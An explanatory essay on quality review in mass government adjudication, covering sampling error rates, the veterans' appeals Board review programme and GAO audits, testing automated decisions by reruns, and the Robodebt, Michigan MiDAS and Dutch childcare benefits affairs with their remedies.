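Unlike appeals, quality review therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. If the hypothetical agency made a million decisions instead of 100,000, the sample it needs would hardly change. But at three hours a case, checking 3,460 decisions would take about 10,400 hours, more than all the review time the agency has. With a margin of error of 2 points, it would need to check only 864 cases, taking about 2,600 hours, which is probably a better use of its staff.

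The required sample size grows in proportion to the number of subgroups that need separate estimates. An agency that wants an estimate within 5 percentage points for each of 20 offices needs about 2,770 cases, and the difference between any two offices will still have a margin of error of about 7 points. The same applies to language groups, types of claim or versions of a program.

Samples drawn by subgroup also need weighting when an agency combines them. Suppose one office decides 90,000 claims with 95% accuracy and another decides 10,000 with 75% accuracy. The simple average of the two rates is 85%, but 93% of all the claims are decided correctly. GAO found that the Veterans Benefits Administration, which makes the first decisions on veterans' claims, took the same number of claims from each regional office and did not adjust for their different workloads. It was also checking about 39%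 more claims than it needed for the precision it wanted, which took staff away from other quality work.

Serious errors may be too rare to estimate this way. An agency that checks n cases and finds no errors of a particular type can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 3,000 cases therefore suggests a rate below about 1 in 1,000.

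Random samples measure common errors well but are a poor way to discover rare ones. In an agency that makes a million decisions a year, an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 affects nearly 1,000 people. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the error would affect 100 people a year, and a random sample of 3,000 decisions would miss it entirely 74% of the time.

### The veterans' Board experiment

For nearly 15 years the Board's quality review also worked as an experiment, because the Board randomly selected the 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions that were reviewed. A team of full-time staff attorneys read these drafts before the Board issued them. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could then correct the draft. The Board wanted the programme to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back.

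Drafts were selected for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts were alike on average, and any later difference between them would have to come from the review. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analyzed internal records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. With so many cases, their estimates were precise, so they are unlikely to have missed a useful effect.

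The comparison would miss any improvement shared by both groups, such as judges writing every opinion more carefully because any of them might be selected. The court's behaviour gives little sign of this. *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) reports that by 2018 the court was still sending back almost 80% of the cases it decided, and that the share of its criticisms that concerned inadequate explanations had been rising for a decade.

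The review seems to have failed because the attorneys objected to so little. Two of the researchers, Ho and Marcus, described this in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research). The attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the rate at which the court found it in the same decisions. When they found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court reversed it or sent it back about three-quarters of the time.

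A bigger sample would not have accounted for the defects reviewers miss, because the margin of error covers only chance variation in which cases are sampled. Suppose 30% of decisions have a defect and reviewers recognise one in six of them. They will report an error rate of 5%, and checking 3,460 cases will only narrow the margin of error around that wrong figure. Such a review also can't correct much, because if reviewers object to 5% of drafts, the other 95% will stay unchanged even if every correction is perfect.

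Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The same office looked for errors and produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, so each error it recorded made the Board look worse. The Board's performance measures also affected its funding. The accuracy rate stayed between 91% and 95% for more than a decade. In 2018 the Board decided 85,288 cases, up from 52,661 the year before, and reported 94% accuracy. Ames and colleagues describe the programme as a way to placate Congress by making the Board appear accurate.

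David Ames, who took part in both studies and wrote the 2018 article with Ridgway, used to run the review office. In SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, he said that some of the Board's best attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". He has also designed an alternative, so he isn't neutral, but the case against the programme rests on the randomised comparison. The evidence from that comparison that the review failed is stronger than the evidence from the documents about why it failed.

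The lenient counting began after auditors concluded in 2002 that the Board was counting too many errors. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) found that 38% of the deficiencies recorded in fiscal 2001 were in a category called "format", which covered grammar, spelling and the layout of a decision. Leaving these out would have raised that year's reported accuracy from 87% to 92%. GAO was right that a spelling mistake shouldn't count the same as a misread medical report. But the five-point change was as large as the monthly margin of error, so an accuracy rate means little unless the reader knows what was counted as an error.

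### Reported accuracy and the court's remands

The Board reports that well over 90% of its decisions are free of error, while the court sends back about 80% of those it reviews. The fiscal 2022 figures for clear errors and court outcomes come from *Statement of Shane L. Liermann* (Liermann, 2023), testimony on behalf of Disabled American Veterans, which represents claimants.

| Measure, fiscal 2022 | Cases covered | Result |
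|---|---|---|
| Any error under the Board's standards | 1,779 randomly chosen drafts from the newer system | 8% contained an error |
| "Clear and unmistakable" error that changed the outcome | More than 3,400 drafts from both systems | 4 errors |
| Outcome at the court | 8,164 appeals that the court finished | 5% fully affirmed, 84% reversed or sent back at least in part |

Part of the gap comes from who appeals. Veterans take only 8–9% of Board decisions to the court, according to Hennings. Out of 1,000 decisions, that would be about 85 appeals, of which the court would send back about 68. A review that reports 94% accuracy would find errors in 60 of the same 1,000. The totals are close, but they can't cover the same decisions, because the court also sends back most of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed.

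The reviewers and the court also look for different things. The Board's reviewers record an error only if it is "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. The court asks, among other things, whether the Board explained its "reasons or bases" well enough for the veteran and the court to follow them. Inadequate explanations made up about three-quarters of the reasons for remand that the Board recorded between 2019 and 2022. If a decision reaches the right result but explains it badly, the reviewers may pass it while the court sends it back.

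A remand therefore doesn't mean that the veteran should have won. Ridgway and Ames describe a study of 225 issues that the court sent back in early 2011 (one appeal can raise several issues). The Board eventually granted 92 of them, 60 by relying on new evidence and 32 (14% of the 225) on the evidence already in the file. Ridgway and Ames treat this 14% as the rate at which remands corrected a mistake by the Board. The true rate may be slightly higher, since the department probably should have gathered some of the new evidence in the first place.

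The court isn't a uniform standard either. Of the eight judges active in fiscal 2016, one affirmed 52% of issues and another affirmed 20%. Many cases never reach a judge because the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers agree to send the case back, and the clerk of the court approves the agreement. Court officials told GAO that such agreements generally acknowledge a factual or legal error or a need for more information. The Board replied that the agreements often have no bearing on the quality of its decisions, and pointed out that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions outright each year.

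Neither figure shows what share of veterans the Board wrongly refused. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to take a random sample of refusals and judge whether each veteran should have won.

### The 2023 audit and what has changed since

GAO's audit found that even the calculation of the Board's accuracy rate was unreliable. One official chose the data and calculated the rate without a written procedure or anyone checking the work. The Board had lost the original error counts for fiscal 2019 and 2020, so GAO could not verify the published rates for those years. The Board also supplied two versions of its 2020 to 2022 error data for the newer appeals, and nobody could explain why they differed. One version had 208 errors in 2020 and the other had 199.

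The audit also found that the Board made little use of the errors it did record. Judges could ignore the reviewers' memoranda, and the Board did not track whether they corrected their drafts before sending them to veterans. It had not studied why its most common errors occurred or why the court sent cases back. Mistakes about jurisdiction fell from about 20% of recorded errors in fiscal 2020 and 2021 to 4% in 2022. Officials did not know why, which makes the improvement hard to repeat.

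GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the audit's web page, lists four recommendations and the Board's response to them. In December 2024 the Board adopted a written procedure under which an official in its budget office certifies the data and the calculation. Judges now have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and the Board internally reports a "compliance rate" that officials describe as high. GAO closed the two recommendations that these changes addressed. The other two, on studying the causes of errors and the consistency of judges, were still open when GAO updated them in March 2025. The Board has also given its "accuracy rate" a more modest name, the "quality assurance rate".

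These changes make the figure easier to reproduce, but they don't test whether the reviewers recognise errors, which was the main weakness Ho and colleagues found. Hennings reports that the reviewers recorded 159 errors in 3,598 decisions in fiscal 2024, compared with 261 in about 3,400 two years earlier. The drop could mean better decisions or more lenient reviewers, and only an outside check could show which.

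The dispute over consistency is about principle. In December 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 2021-10 on quality assurance, which encourages agencies, among other things, to assess whether they decide cases of the same type consistently. The Board rejected similar advice from GAO, arguing that its judges must be independent and that forcing them to agree would be wrong. But measuring how often judges differ doesn't force any of them to change a decision. If one judge has misread a precedent and refuses every claim of a certain kind, the Board needs to know, and the judge remains free to disagree after being told.

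A bill introduced in Congress in December 2025, the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, would require the Board's annual report to identify what contributes to delays and remands. The bill got through committee in the House of Representatives in May 2026, according to the tracking site Congress Docket.

### How other programmes sample

The Social Security Administration concentrates its reviews on approvals. It says the law requires it to review at least half of the disability insurance awards that state offices make at the initial and reconsideration stages. It does this before payment starts, so it can correct a wrong award without later demanding the money back. If only a small share of refusals are reviewed, examiners may have a reason to refuse doubtful claims.

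At the next level, Social Security's Appeals Council looked for patterns in the cases it was already reviewing. Staff recorded the errors they found in judges' decisions and plotted them on "heat maps". These showed whether many judges made the same error, which would suggest confusing guidance, or whether one judge kept making it, in which case the agency could give that judge direct feedback. Since 2011 judges have also been able to use a tool called "How MI Doing?" to see why the Council sent their decisions back, compare their figures with those of other judges and take training on the point they got wrong.

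Curda cited this as an example for the veterans' Board. It connects each error to a likely cause and to someone who can address it, which the Board's accuracy rate does not. There is much less evidence on how far it reduced errors. Ames and colleagues wrote that almost nothing was known about whether such quality programmes work, and their own randomised test covered only the veterans' Board.

States run American unemployment insurance under federal rules, and each checks a random sample of its decisions every quarter. *Benefits Timeliness and Quality Review System* (2019), a federal filing on the method, sets the annual sample at 240 decisions for states that make fewer than 100,000 a year and 400 for the rest. In 2018 the states' totals ranged from about 7,700 decisions to 765,000. States divide the sample equally between disputes over why someone left a job and all other issues, so each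 type gets its own estimate.

They also check 80 or 160 appeal decisions a year, depending on the number of appeals. These samples are small, so for a small state the margin of error on appeals quality is about 9 points over a year and 18 over a quarter. A quarterly figure can therefore reveal little except a very large drop in quality. Federal reviewers rescore half of a quarterly appeals sample after the state has scored it, which tests the state's reviewers as well as its decisions. The veterans' Board has no equivalent check.

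Missing records can make even a well-drawn sample unreliable. Most states could produce nearly all their files in 2018, but South Carolina could not fully evaluate 23 of its 83 sampled appeals because documents or recordings were missing. If 80% of the other 60 had passed, the pass rate for the whole sample could have been anywhere from 58% to 86%, depending on how many of the 23 would have passed.

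Food aid in the US shows that outside checks don't remove the temptation to report a low error rate. States review a random sample of households that receive benefits and another of refusals and terminations, and federal staff recheck some of the cases. A state with a persistently high error rate can owe the federal government money. The US Department of Agriculture published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016 because it had found bias in many states' reviews. Several states later paid to settle federal claims over how they had handled errors in their samples.

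### Random, targeted and blind checks

An agency that wants to correct as many errors as possible will do better by reviewing suspicious cases than by reviewing cases at random. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions, of which 5,000 are wrong. A risk score flags 10,000 of the decisions, and 2,000 of these are wrong. Checking 1,000 of the flagged decisions would find about 200 errors, while checking 1,000 chosen at random from all decisions would find about 50.

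But the other 3,000 errors are among the 90,000 decisions that the score didn't flag. An agency that checks only flagged cases will never find these errors or know how many there are. The problem is worse if the agency built the score from past appeals, because the score will be more likely to flag the kinds of error that people already contest.

The agency can both measure and correct errors if it records each case's chance of selection. Suppose it flags 10% of cases, then checks 700 of those and 300 of the rest. If 20% of the first group and 3.3% of the second are wrong, the overall error rate is about 5% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3%). The agency finds about 150 errors, compared with 200 if all 1,000 checks had gone to flagged cases, but it gets a usable estimate of the overall error rate and some chance of noticing a fault that its score doesn't detect.

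How the reviewer reads the file matters as much as how the agency chose it. A reviewer who sees the first decision and must justify any objection to a judge tends not to object to doubtful points. In a blind second decision, another official decides the case from the same evidence without seeing the first result, and the agency compares the two decisions. This takes longer than reading a draft decision, but the second official can't defer to the first.

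If each official wrongly decides a share e of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in

$$2e(1-e)$$

of them. At an error rate of 10%, that is 18%. In a sample of 500 files, a third reader would have to settle about 90 disagreements.

Officials with the same training and guidance tend to make the same mistakes, so the rate of disagreement can understate the error rate. Disagreement can also reflect honest differences of judgement, as the veterans' department acknowledged in 2002.

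A reviewer can check, for example, whether the result was right on the evidence, whether the agency gathered the evidence it should have, and whether the letter explained the result. An agency that reports these findings separately avoids much of the confusion between the Board's 94% and the court's 80%. It can also see what to fix, since a badly written letter and a missing medical report need different remedies.

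### Who has to act on a finding

Sampling by itself corrects few errors. In fiscal 2022, the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked from the newer system. GAO estimated from this that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under that system may have contained an error. Even if the judges had corrected all 144 drafts, well over a thousand other flawed decisions would still have gone to veterans. Most of the benefit of sampling therefore has to come from the agency addressing the causes of the errors.

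In the newer appeals, for example, 31% of the errors that reviewers recorded between fiscal 2020 and 2022 were unnecessary remands to the regional level. Officials suspected that judges were still applying the old system's rules, thinking this helped the veteran. If so, one clear instruction might reduce these errors more than hundreds of memoranda would. In 2023, the Board formed a team to study the problem, but the team had no written goals or measures of success.

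It helps to separate responsibility for correcting a case from responsibility for fixing the cause of the error. The person with authority to decide the case should have to correct the error or record why they disagree, by a deadline, as the Board's judges now do. The agency also has to name someone who can change the guidance, training or software that caused the error. That person needs to know how many cases the same fault may have affected, because redoing them is a much larger job than correcting the sample.

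Pressure to act on the wrong finding can make things worse. Ridgway and Ames show that between fiscal 2009 and 2016, the Board's denials fell from 45% to 24% of issues and its own remands to the regional offices rose from 37% to 54%, while the share of issues it granted stayed between 12% and 15%. They blame the court's demand for fuller explanations, which they think led the Board to send cases back for more work that didn't benefit most veterans. The timing alone doesn't prove this, but a manager told to reduce court remands could easily respond by sending more cases back to the regional offices.

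The official who reports the accuracy figure should also not control how reviewers count errors. The budget office now certifies the Board's calculation, which protects against lost data and bad arithmetic. To protect against lenient reviewers, people outside the Board whose own performance doesn't depend on the result would need to recheck some of the cases those reviewers passed.

### Rerunning automated decisions

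The technology news site MeriTalk reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal 2025 and cut the average processing time from 141.5 days to 80.7, which officials attribute partly to automation. The department also reported an accuracy of 94.02%, which would mean about 180,000 of those claims contained an error. To tell whether automation has made errors more or less common, the department would need separate samples of claims handled with and without it, because an overall rate combines the two.

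The sample size formula works the same way for automated decisions, but each version of a program is a new subgroup. A clean sample from the spring is weak evidence about a version installed in June. An agency that updates its software every month and wants an estimate within 5 percentage points for each version needs about 1,660 checks a year, assuming 90% accuracy. If it reports only a single annual rate, a bad month may go unnoticed.

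An agency can also rerun an automated decision with one fact in the file changed and see whether the outcome changes. This test is impossible with human officials, because an official who has already read a case can't forget it, and two officials differ in many ways at once. Rerunning a program costs very little, so the agency can test every decision instead of a few hundred.

Suppose an agency wants to check whether an applicant's postcode, which should have no bearing on entitlement, affects its decisions. It should first rerun 10,000 refused applications unchanged, because some systems, including those based on language models, can give different answers to the same question. It can then rerun them with only the postcode changed. If 20 refusals become approvals in the first run and 200 in the second, about 180 of the refusals probably depended on where the applicant lived. The agency can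 detect this problem without deciding who deserved the benefit. It can also change a fact that should affect the decision. If it raises an applicant's income above the legal limit and the system still approves the claim, the system is probably ignoring the income field.

Rerunning decisions reveals inconsistencies but misses errors that the program repeats, such as misreading a scanned medical report or applying an unlawful rule. Changing one fact can create an impossible person, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work history, whose result means little. A program may also treat people from one area badly without using their postcode, by relying on something that varies with it, such as the name of a school or employer.

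For these reasons the agency still needs people to check a random sample of decisions against the evidence, and sometimes to contact the applicant when the file may be wrong. The reruns can cover millions of decisions, while the human sample stays at a few hundred or a few thousand. For both checks, the agency has to keep the exact data the program used, the version that ran and the result it gave. Without these records, it will be no better able to check a decision than South Carolina was with its missing files.

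## When one fault affects thousands of cases

When a sample or a rerun turns up wrong decisions, the agency has to find out whether they are unrelated mistakes or one mistake repeated. Officials mostly make unrelated mistakes, such as misreading a medical report or overlooking a letter. A program follows the same instructions for every file, so a defect in its code, data or model recurs in every case with the feature that triggers it.

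Two hypothetical systems each decide 100,000 cases a year. In the first, officials independently get 2% of cases wrong, which nearly always means between 1,900 and 2,100 wrong decisions. In the second, a program normally makes no errors, but each year it has a 1 in 50 chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong. It also averages 2,000 wrong decisions a year, but it makes none in most years and 100,000 in a year with the fault. Real faults rarely affect every case, but a review team sized for the average would still be far too small for a bad year.

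Officials can share a fault too, if they all follow the same wrong guidance. The advantage of a shared fault is that a single correction protects every future applicant, whereas the separate lapses of 200 officials can't all be fixed at once.

Appeals alone don't correct a fault that affects thousands of cases. Suppose a fault wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year, and 5% of them appeal and win. The agency pays those 500 people, the other 9,500 get nothing, and the next year it refuses another 10,000. Dozens of reviewers may have shared the 500 appeals, each seeing only a small share of them and closing each file once the appellant had won.

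### Robodebt

Australian benefits for unemployed people and students depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. The legal magazine LSJ describes how, from 2015, a government scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the earnings recipients had reported with their annual income from the tax office. An automated process spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the reported earnings, the system raised a debt.

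Take a student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half and claims benefit while earning nothing. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the system finds an overpayment of A$175 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in all. The student owes nothing. (The benefit rules here are simplified.)

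Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. An expert witness to the later royal commission explained in The Conversation that it was especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. People who disagreed had to prove their earnings, sometimes from years earlier. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them.

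Benefit recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why averaging was unlawful. According to a minister's remarks in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the royal commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt. That is about one ruling for every 900 people who lost money.

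The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not appeal against Carney's decisions, but it kept using averaging. The Canberra Times pointed out that an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the case would have become public. By accepting defeat in each case, the department avoided a public ruling on the method.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that the branch's 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, but a small team could have read the benefit rulings and noticed that many gave the same reason.

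The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, APRA. The same summary reports that averaging continued until November 2019, which was 32 months after Carney's first decision. Most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, according to the Australian Government's response to the commission. Stopping when Carney ruled would therefore have spared many of them.

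### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. The program looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the program could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reading the file. Fraud requires intent, but the program accepted a missing reply as sufficient evidence of it. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum. Lawsuits also alleged that MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

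The Associated Press (2017) reported that a later review found 93% of the findings the computer made between October 2013 and early August 2015 were wrong. At least 20,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Bridge Michigan gives 40,000, which probably includes cases in which staff played some part.

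The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. That implies about 92% were reversed, almost the same as the 93% error rate. If both figures describe similar cases, people whom the computer had wrongly accused were no more likely to appeal than people who had committed fraud, so the sorting that Shavell relied on seems to have failed. One possible explanation is the auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not properly told people they were accused, so they could not appeal in time.

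Staff took over the decisions after about 22 months of computer-only findings. More than a year later, U.S. Representative Sander Levin was still urging the state to re-examine all of the computer's findings on its own initiative (Michigan Public, 2016).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and later checked whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the bill and prove that they had. Under the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law, a parent who could not document the full contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance. Someone who had received €10,000 but lacked proof of a €300 payment could owe all €10,000. Demands could go back five years, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional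 law.

A self-learning risk model selected applications for closer checks and used citizenship as one of its indicators, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. Officials then interpreted the law in a way that turned small discrepancies into large debts. Correcting only the model would have changed who faced these debts without making them less harsh.

Between 2012 and 2019, the authority also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people malicious or grossly negligent. The label was unjustified in 94% of cases, often because officials had recorded no proper reason or evidence.

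Many parents appealed, and some won in the lower courts. The tax authority then appealed to the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, which accepted the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019. Dutch officials could therefore rely on the court's rulings, even though those rulings misread the law, whereas Australian officials had ignored a tribunal that interpreted the law correctly.

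The Raad van State concluded in its own review, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), that it should have changed course sooner, and it apologised. It still considered full repayment appropriate for parents who could prove nothing, but not for those with partial records. The court did not reopen closed appeals on its own initiative, though it did consider parents' requests for revision.

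The government had earlier warnings. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo about serious problems in the system. Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020.

### Compensation so far

Courts and governments have taken years to settle what the victims should get. The table draws on SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), and the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each of the first two averages is the fund divided by the number of people.

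| | Practice ended | Compensation decided | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, second settlement | November 2019 | June 2026 | About 125,000 | A$3,800 |
| MiDAS class action | August 2015 | January 2024 | About 3,000 | $6,700 before costs |
| Dutch parents, basic awards | October 2019 | Almost all by December 2025 | 43,753 | €40,400 |

The A$475 million for Robodebt's victims comes on top of an earlier A$112 million settlement, which predated the royal commission's findings about what officials had known. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, including refunded and cancelled debts, which is more than three times what it took from people. In September 2026 parliament passed a law so that recipients won't pay tax on the new payments or lose benefits because of them, according to the legislation tracker OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*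 (2026). Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the lawsuit is still appealing over its own payout.

The Dutch programme is far from finished. Parents whose losses exceeded the basic award can claim for the rest, and more than 20,000 had applied by June 2026, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. The government aims to pay everyone by the end of 2027. It is closing the waiting list for an older assessment route because clearing it would have taken another ten to twenty years. The main new route had processed just over 500 parents and signed about 75 settlements in its first six months, so it will have to work much faster to meet the target.

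### From one successful appeal to every affected case

In each of these affairs, some people had won their cases, or deserved to, long before the agency looked for others like them. An agency can shorten that delay by taking four steps.

A reviewer who reverses a decision should record whether the reason was new evidence, a misread file, a wrong rule or bad data, and someone has to count those reasons. If an agency normally sees 100 reversals a month for wrongly calculated income, chance alone will move the number by about 10 either way (the square root of 100), so a month with 140 needs an investigation.

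The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended systems to identify tribunal decisions with wider legal consequences, bring them to senior officials and publish them. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Two years later, the welfare organisation ACOSS said the government had still not carried out some of them (Open Forum, *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*).

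To find the other affected cases, the agency has to start from the feature that caused the mistake, such as averaged income, and not from complaints. If the records don't show that feature directly, the agency can rerun its stored files through the old and corrected versions of the program and list every case where the result differs. The list should include people who received too little, repaid a debt without arguing or gave up halfway through an appeal.

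The agency should stop making adverse decisions under a suspect rule and stop collecting debts that depend on it. Suppose the rule produces 5,000 refusals a month, each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $1,000, and there is a 30% chance that a fault in the rule makes all the refusals wrong. Another month of refusals would then cost applicants an expected $1.5 million. Checking the files by hand for a month may well cost less. Approvals can usually continue, so a pause need not delay payments to people who clearly qualify.

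**Reopening without an application.** People who never appealed may also never apply for redress, for the same reasons. The main Dutch scheme relied on applications until the end of 2023 and received 69,577. About 63% of applicants were victims under the scheme's rules. Caseworkers assessed nearly 20,000 of the others in detail, and the scheme could still miss victims who did not apply.

A smaller Dutch scheme for rent, healthcare and child benefits works from the government's own records. By the end of 2025 it had paid about 4,800 people whom officials had wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence, and none of them had to apply. Australia similarly announced automatic refunds for about 470,000 Robodebt debts in 2020.

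An institution can pay individuals without changing the system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems and recommends that campaigners keep up the pressure after an initial victory until the institution has made the change. The sample favours well-documented disputes, so it can't show how often institutions fail to follow through, but Robodebt's 424 rulings illustrate the risk.

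### Citron's cost argument

Investigating a program is expensive because an agency may need engineers, lawyers and programme staff to work out what the code does and how it differs from the law. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that the *Mathews* test, which weighs a safeguard's value against its cost, is poorly suited to this kind of expense. The cost is high and fixed, while the benefit grows with every wrong decision the investigation corrects.

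Suppose an inquiry would cost $500,000 and the person appealing has lost $2,000. Looking only at this case, a judge would never order the inquiry, and would reach the same conclusion in the next thousand cases. The calculation changes if the judge counts everyone affected. An inquiry is worth having when

$$\pi \times N \times (L - k) > F$$

where π is the chance that it finds a correctable fault, N the number of people affected, L the loss to each, k the cost of correcting each case and F the fixed cost of the inquiry. If k is $100 and the fault is certain, the inquiry pays for itself once 264 people are affected. If there is only a 20% chance of finding a fault, it takes about 1,320. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands.

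Individual appeals also take more staff time than investigating the shared fault. If all 10,000 people in the earlier example appealed and each case took three hours, reviewers would spend 30,000 hours. A 2,000-hour investigation followed by a 15-minute check of each file would take 4,500 hours in total and would prevent the next 10,000 wrong refusals.

N and π are hard to know before an agency investigates. It can begin with a cheap rerun of a few hundred files and pay for the full inquiry if the results are suspicious. Citron also warned that hearing officers tend to assume that a computer is right, and proposed an "inquisitorial" form of quality control to do part of the work of hearings. As in Judge Friendly's investigatory model, the institution would have to look for the facts itself, but it would investigate the code as well as the claimant.

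### Deciding many cases together

A class action can settle a question for a whole group in one proceeding. *Group Justice in Administrative Courts* (Zimmerman, 2018) reports that more than 70 American federal agencies have rules for grouping cases, but very few use them. Zimmerman, a law professor who favours wider use of such rules, helped to write a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States.

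The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which hears discrimination complaints from federal employees, is an exception. Its class procedure goes back to a 1970s lawsuit connected with hiring at NASA. A pattern across many applicants could prove discrimination that a rejected applicant could seldom prove from one file.

In August 2018, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims agreed that it could hear class actions, which meant it could correct a faulty rule for a group of veterans instead of sending their cases back one by one. The Federal Circuit narrowed that power in *Skaar v. McDonough* (2022), a case about how the veterans' department estimated radiation doses after a nuclear accident in Spain. It held that a class could not include veterans who had not yet received a decision from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Most people affected by a fault never receive one, so they depend on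 the department to extend any ruling to their cases.

A test case is simpler. British benefit tribunals can choose one appeal as the lead case and pause others that raise the same issue. The result binds the paused cases unless a party persuades the tribunal that its case is different. This reduces the number of hearings, but it helps only people who have already appealed. British social security law often denies everyone else arrears for the period before the test ruling, which saves money but penalises people for not knowing about the mistake.

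An agency can also avoid a test ruling by conceding the case. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a Robodebt debt in Australia's Federal Court, and the government reduced it to zero, which left little for the court to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the government dropped her debt too. In November 2019 the court declared, with the government's consent, that her debt had no valid basis.

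The largest bulk settlement was in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Auditors had refused to pay hospitals for many short stays, saying the patients should have been treated as outpatients, and the hospitals appealed in large numbers. In August 2014 Medicare's administrators offered to pay 68% of the value of eligible claims to any hospital that dropped all its appeals over them. By mid-2015 about 1,900 hospitals had agreed, which closed some 300,000 claims for roughly $1.3 billion. At three hours each, those appeals would have taken about 900,000 hours.

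A hospital with a $6,000 claim could take $4,080 at once or wait years for a hearing. If it had a 75% chance of winning and the appeal cost $500, the appeal was worth $4,000, less than the settlement even before allowing for the delay. Hospitals could not settle only their weak claims, but those with unusually strong claims could refuse the offer. The settlement cleared old cases but did not decide what counted as an inpatient stay. Medicare had tried to define that more clearly for future cases with a rule in 2013.

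The office that hears Medicare appeals has also tried sampling. A judge decides some of a provider's claims and applies the result to the rest. If a provider appeals 400 claims and 24 of the 40 sampled are valid, the provider receives 60% of the value of all 400. The true share could easily be 14 points higher or lower, but the office needs only 40 reviews to decide all the claims.

### What can go wrong with mass corrections

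Group decisions can overlook individual facts. Paying 60% of every claim is reasonable for a hospital with 400 claims, because its gains and losses largely cancel out. For 400 different benefit claimants, it would underpay 240 people and pay 160 who were owed nothing. The remedy is to decide only the shared question for the whole group. A court could rule once that averaged income can't prove a debt, then leave each person's real earnings to a separate check. Some of Robodebt's targets may have received too much benefit, but the averaged figure didn't show it.

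Reopening old cases is also expensive. The Dutch programme has a budget of €11.3 billion, or about €258,000 for each parent recognised as a victim, although the budget also covers children, former partners and debts. The programme had nearly 1,900 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2025. Much of this expense arose because the practice lasted so long that families lost homes and jobs as well as money. An agency that finds a fault within months may only need to recalculate payments and add interest.

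The Dutch added to the work of redress by making separate decisions for different years and forms of help, each of which people could challenge. A Rotterdam court complained about this in rulings reported by Advocatie. By the end of 2025 the compensation programme had received 19,903 objections and still had about 8,700 open. It was finishing about 460 a month and receiving nearly as many.

Mass corrections also create mistakes. A quick first check missed about 14,740 Dutch parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, a third of all those recognised. Parents have received an average of €72,937 for extra damage through one route and €26,000 through another, according to parliamentary answers that 1848 published. The government says the routes serve different groups and use different methods, which may explain some of the gap.

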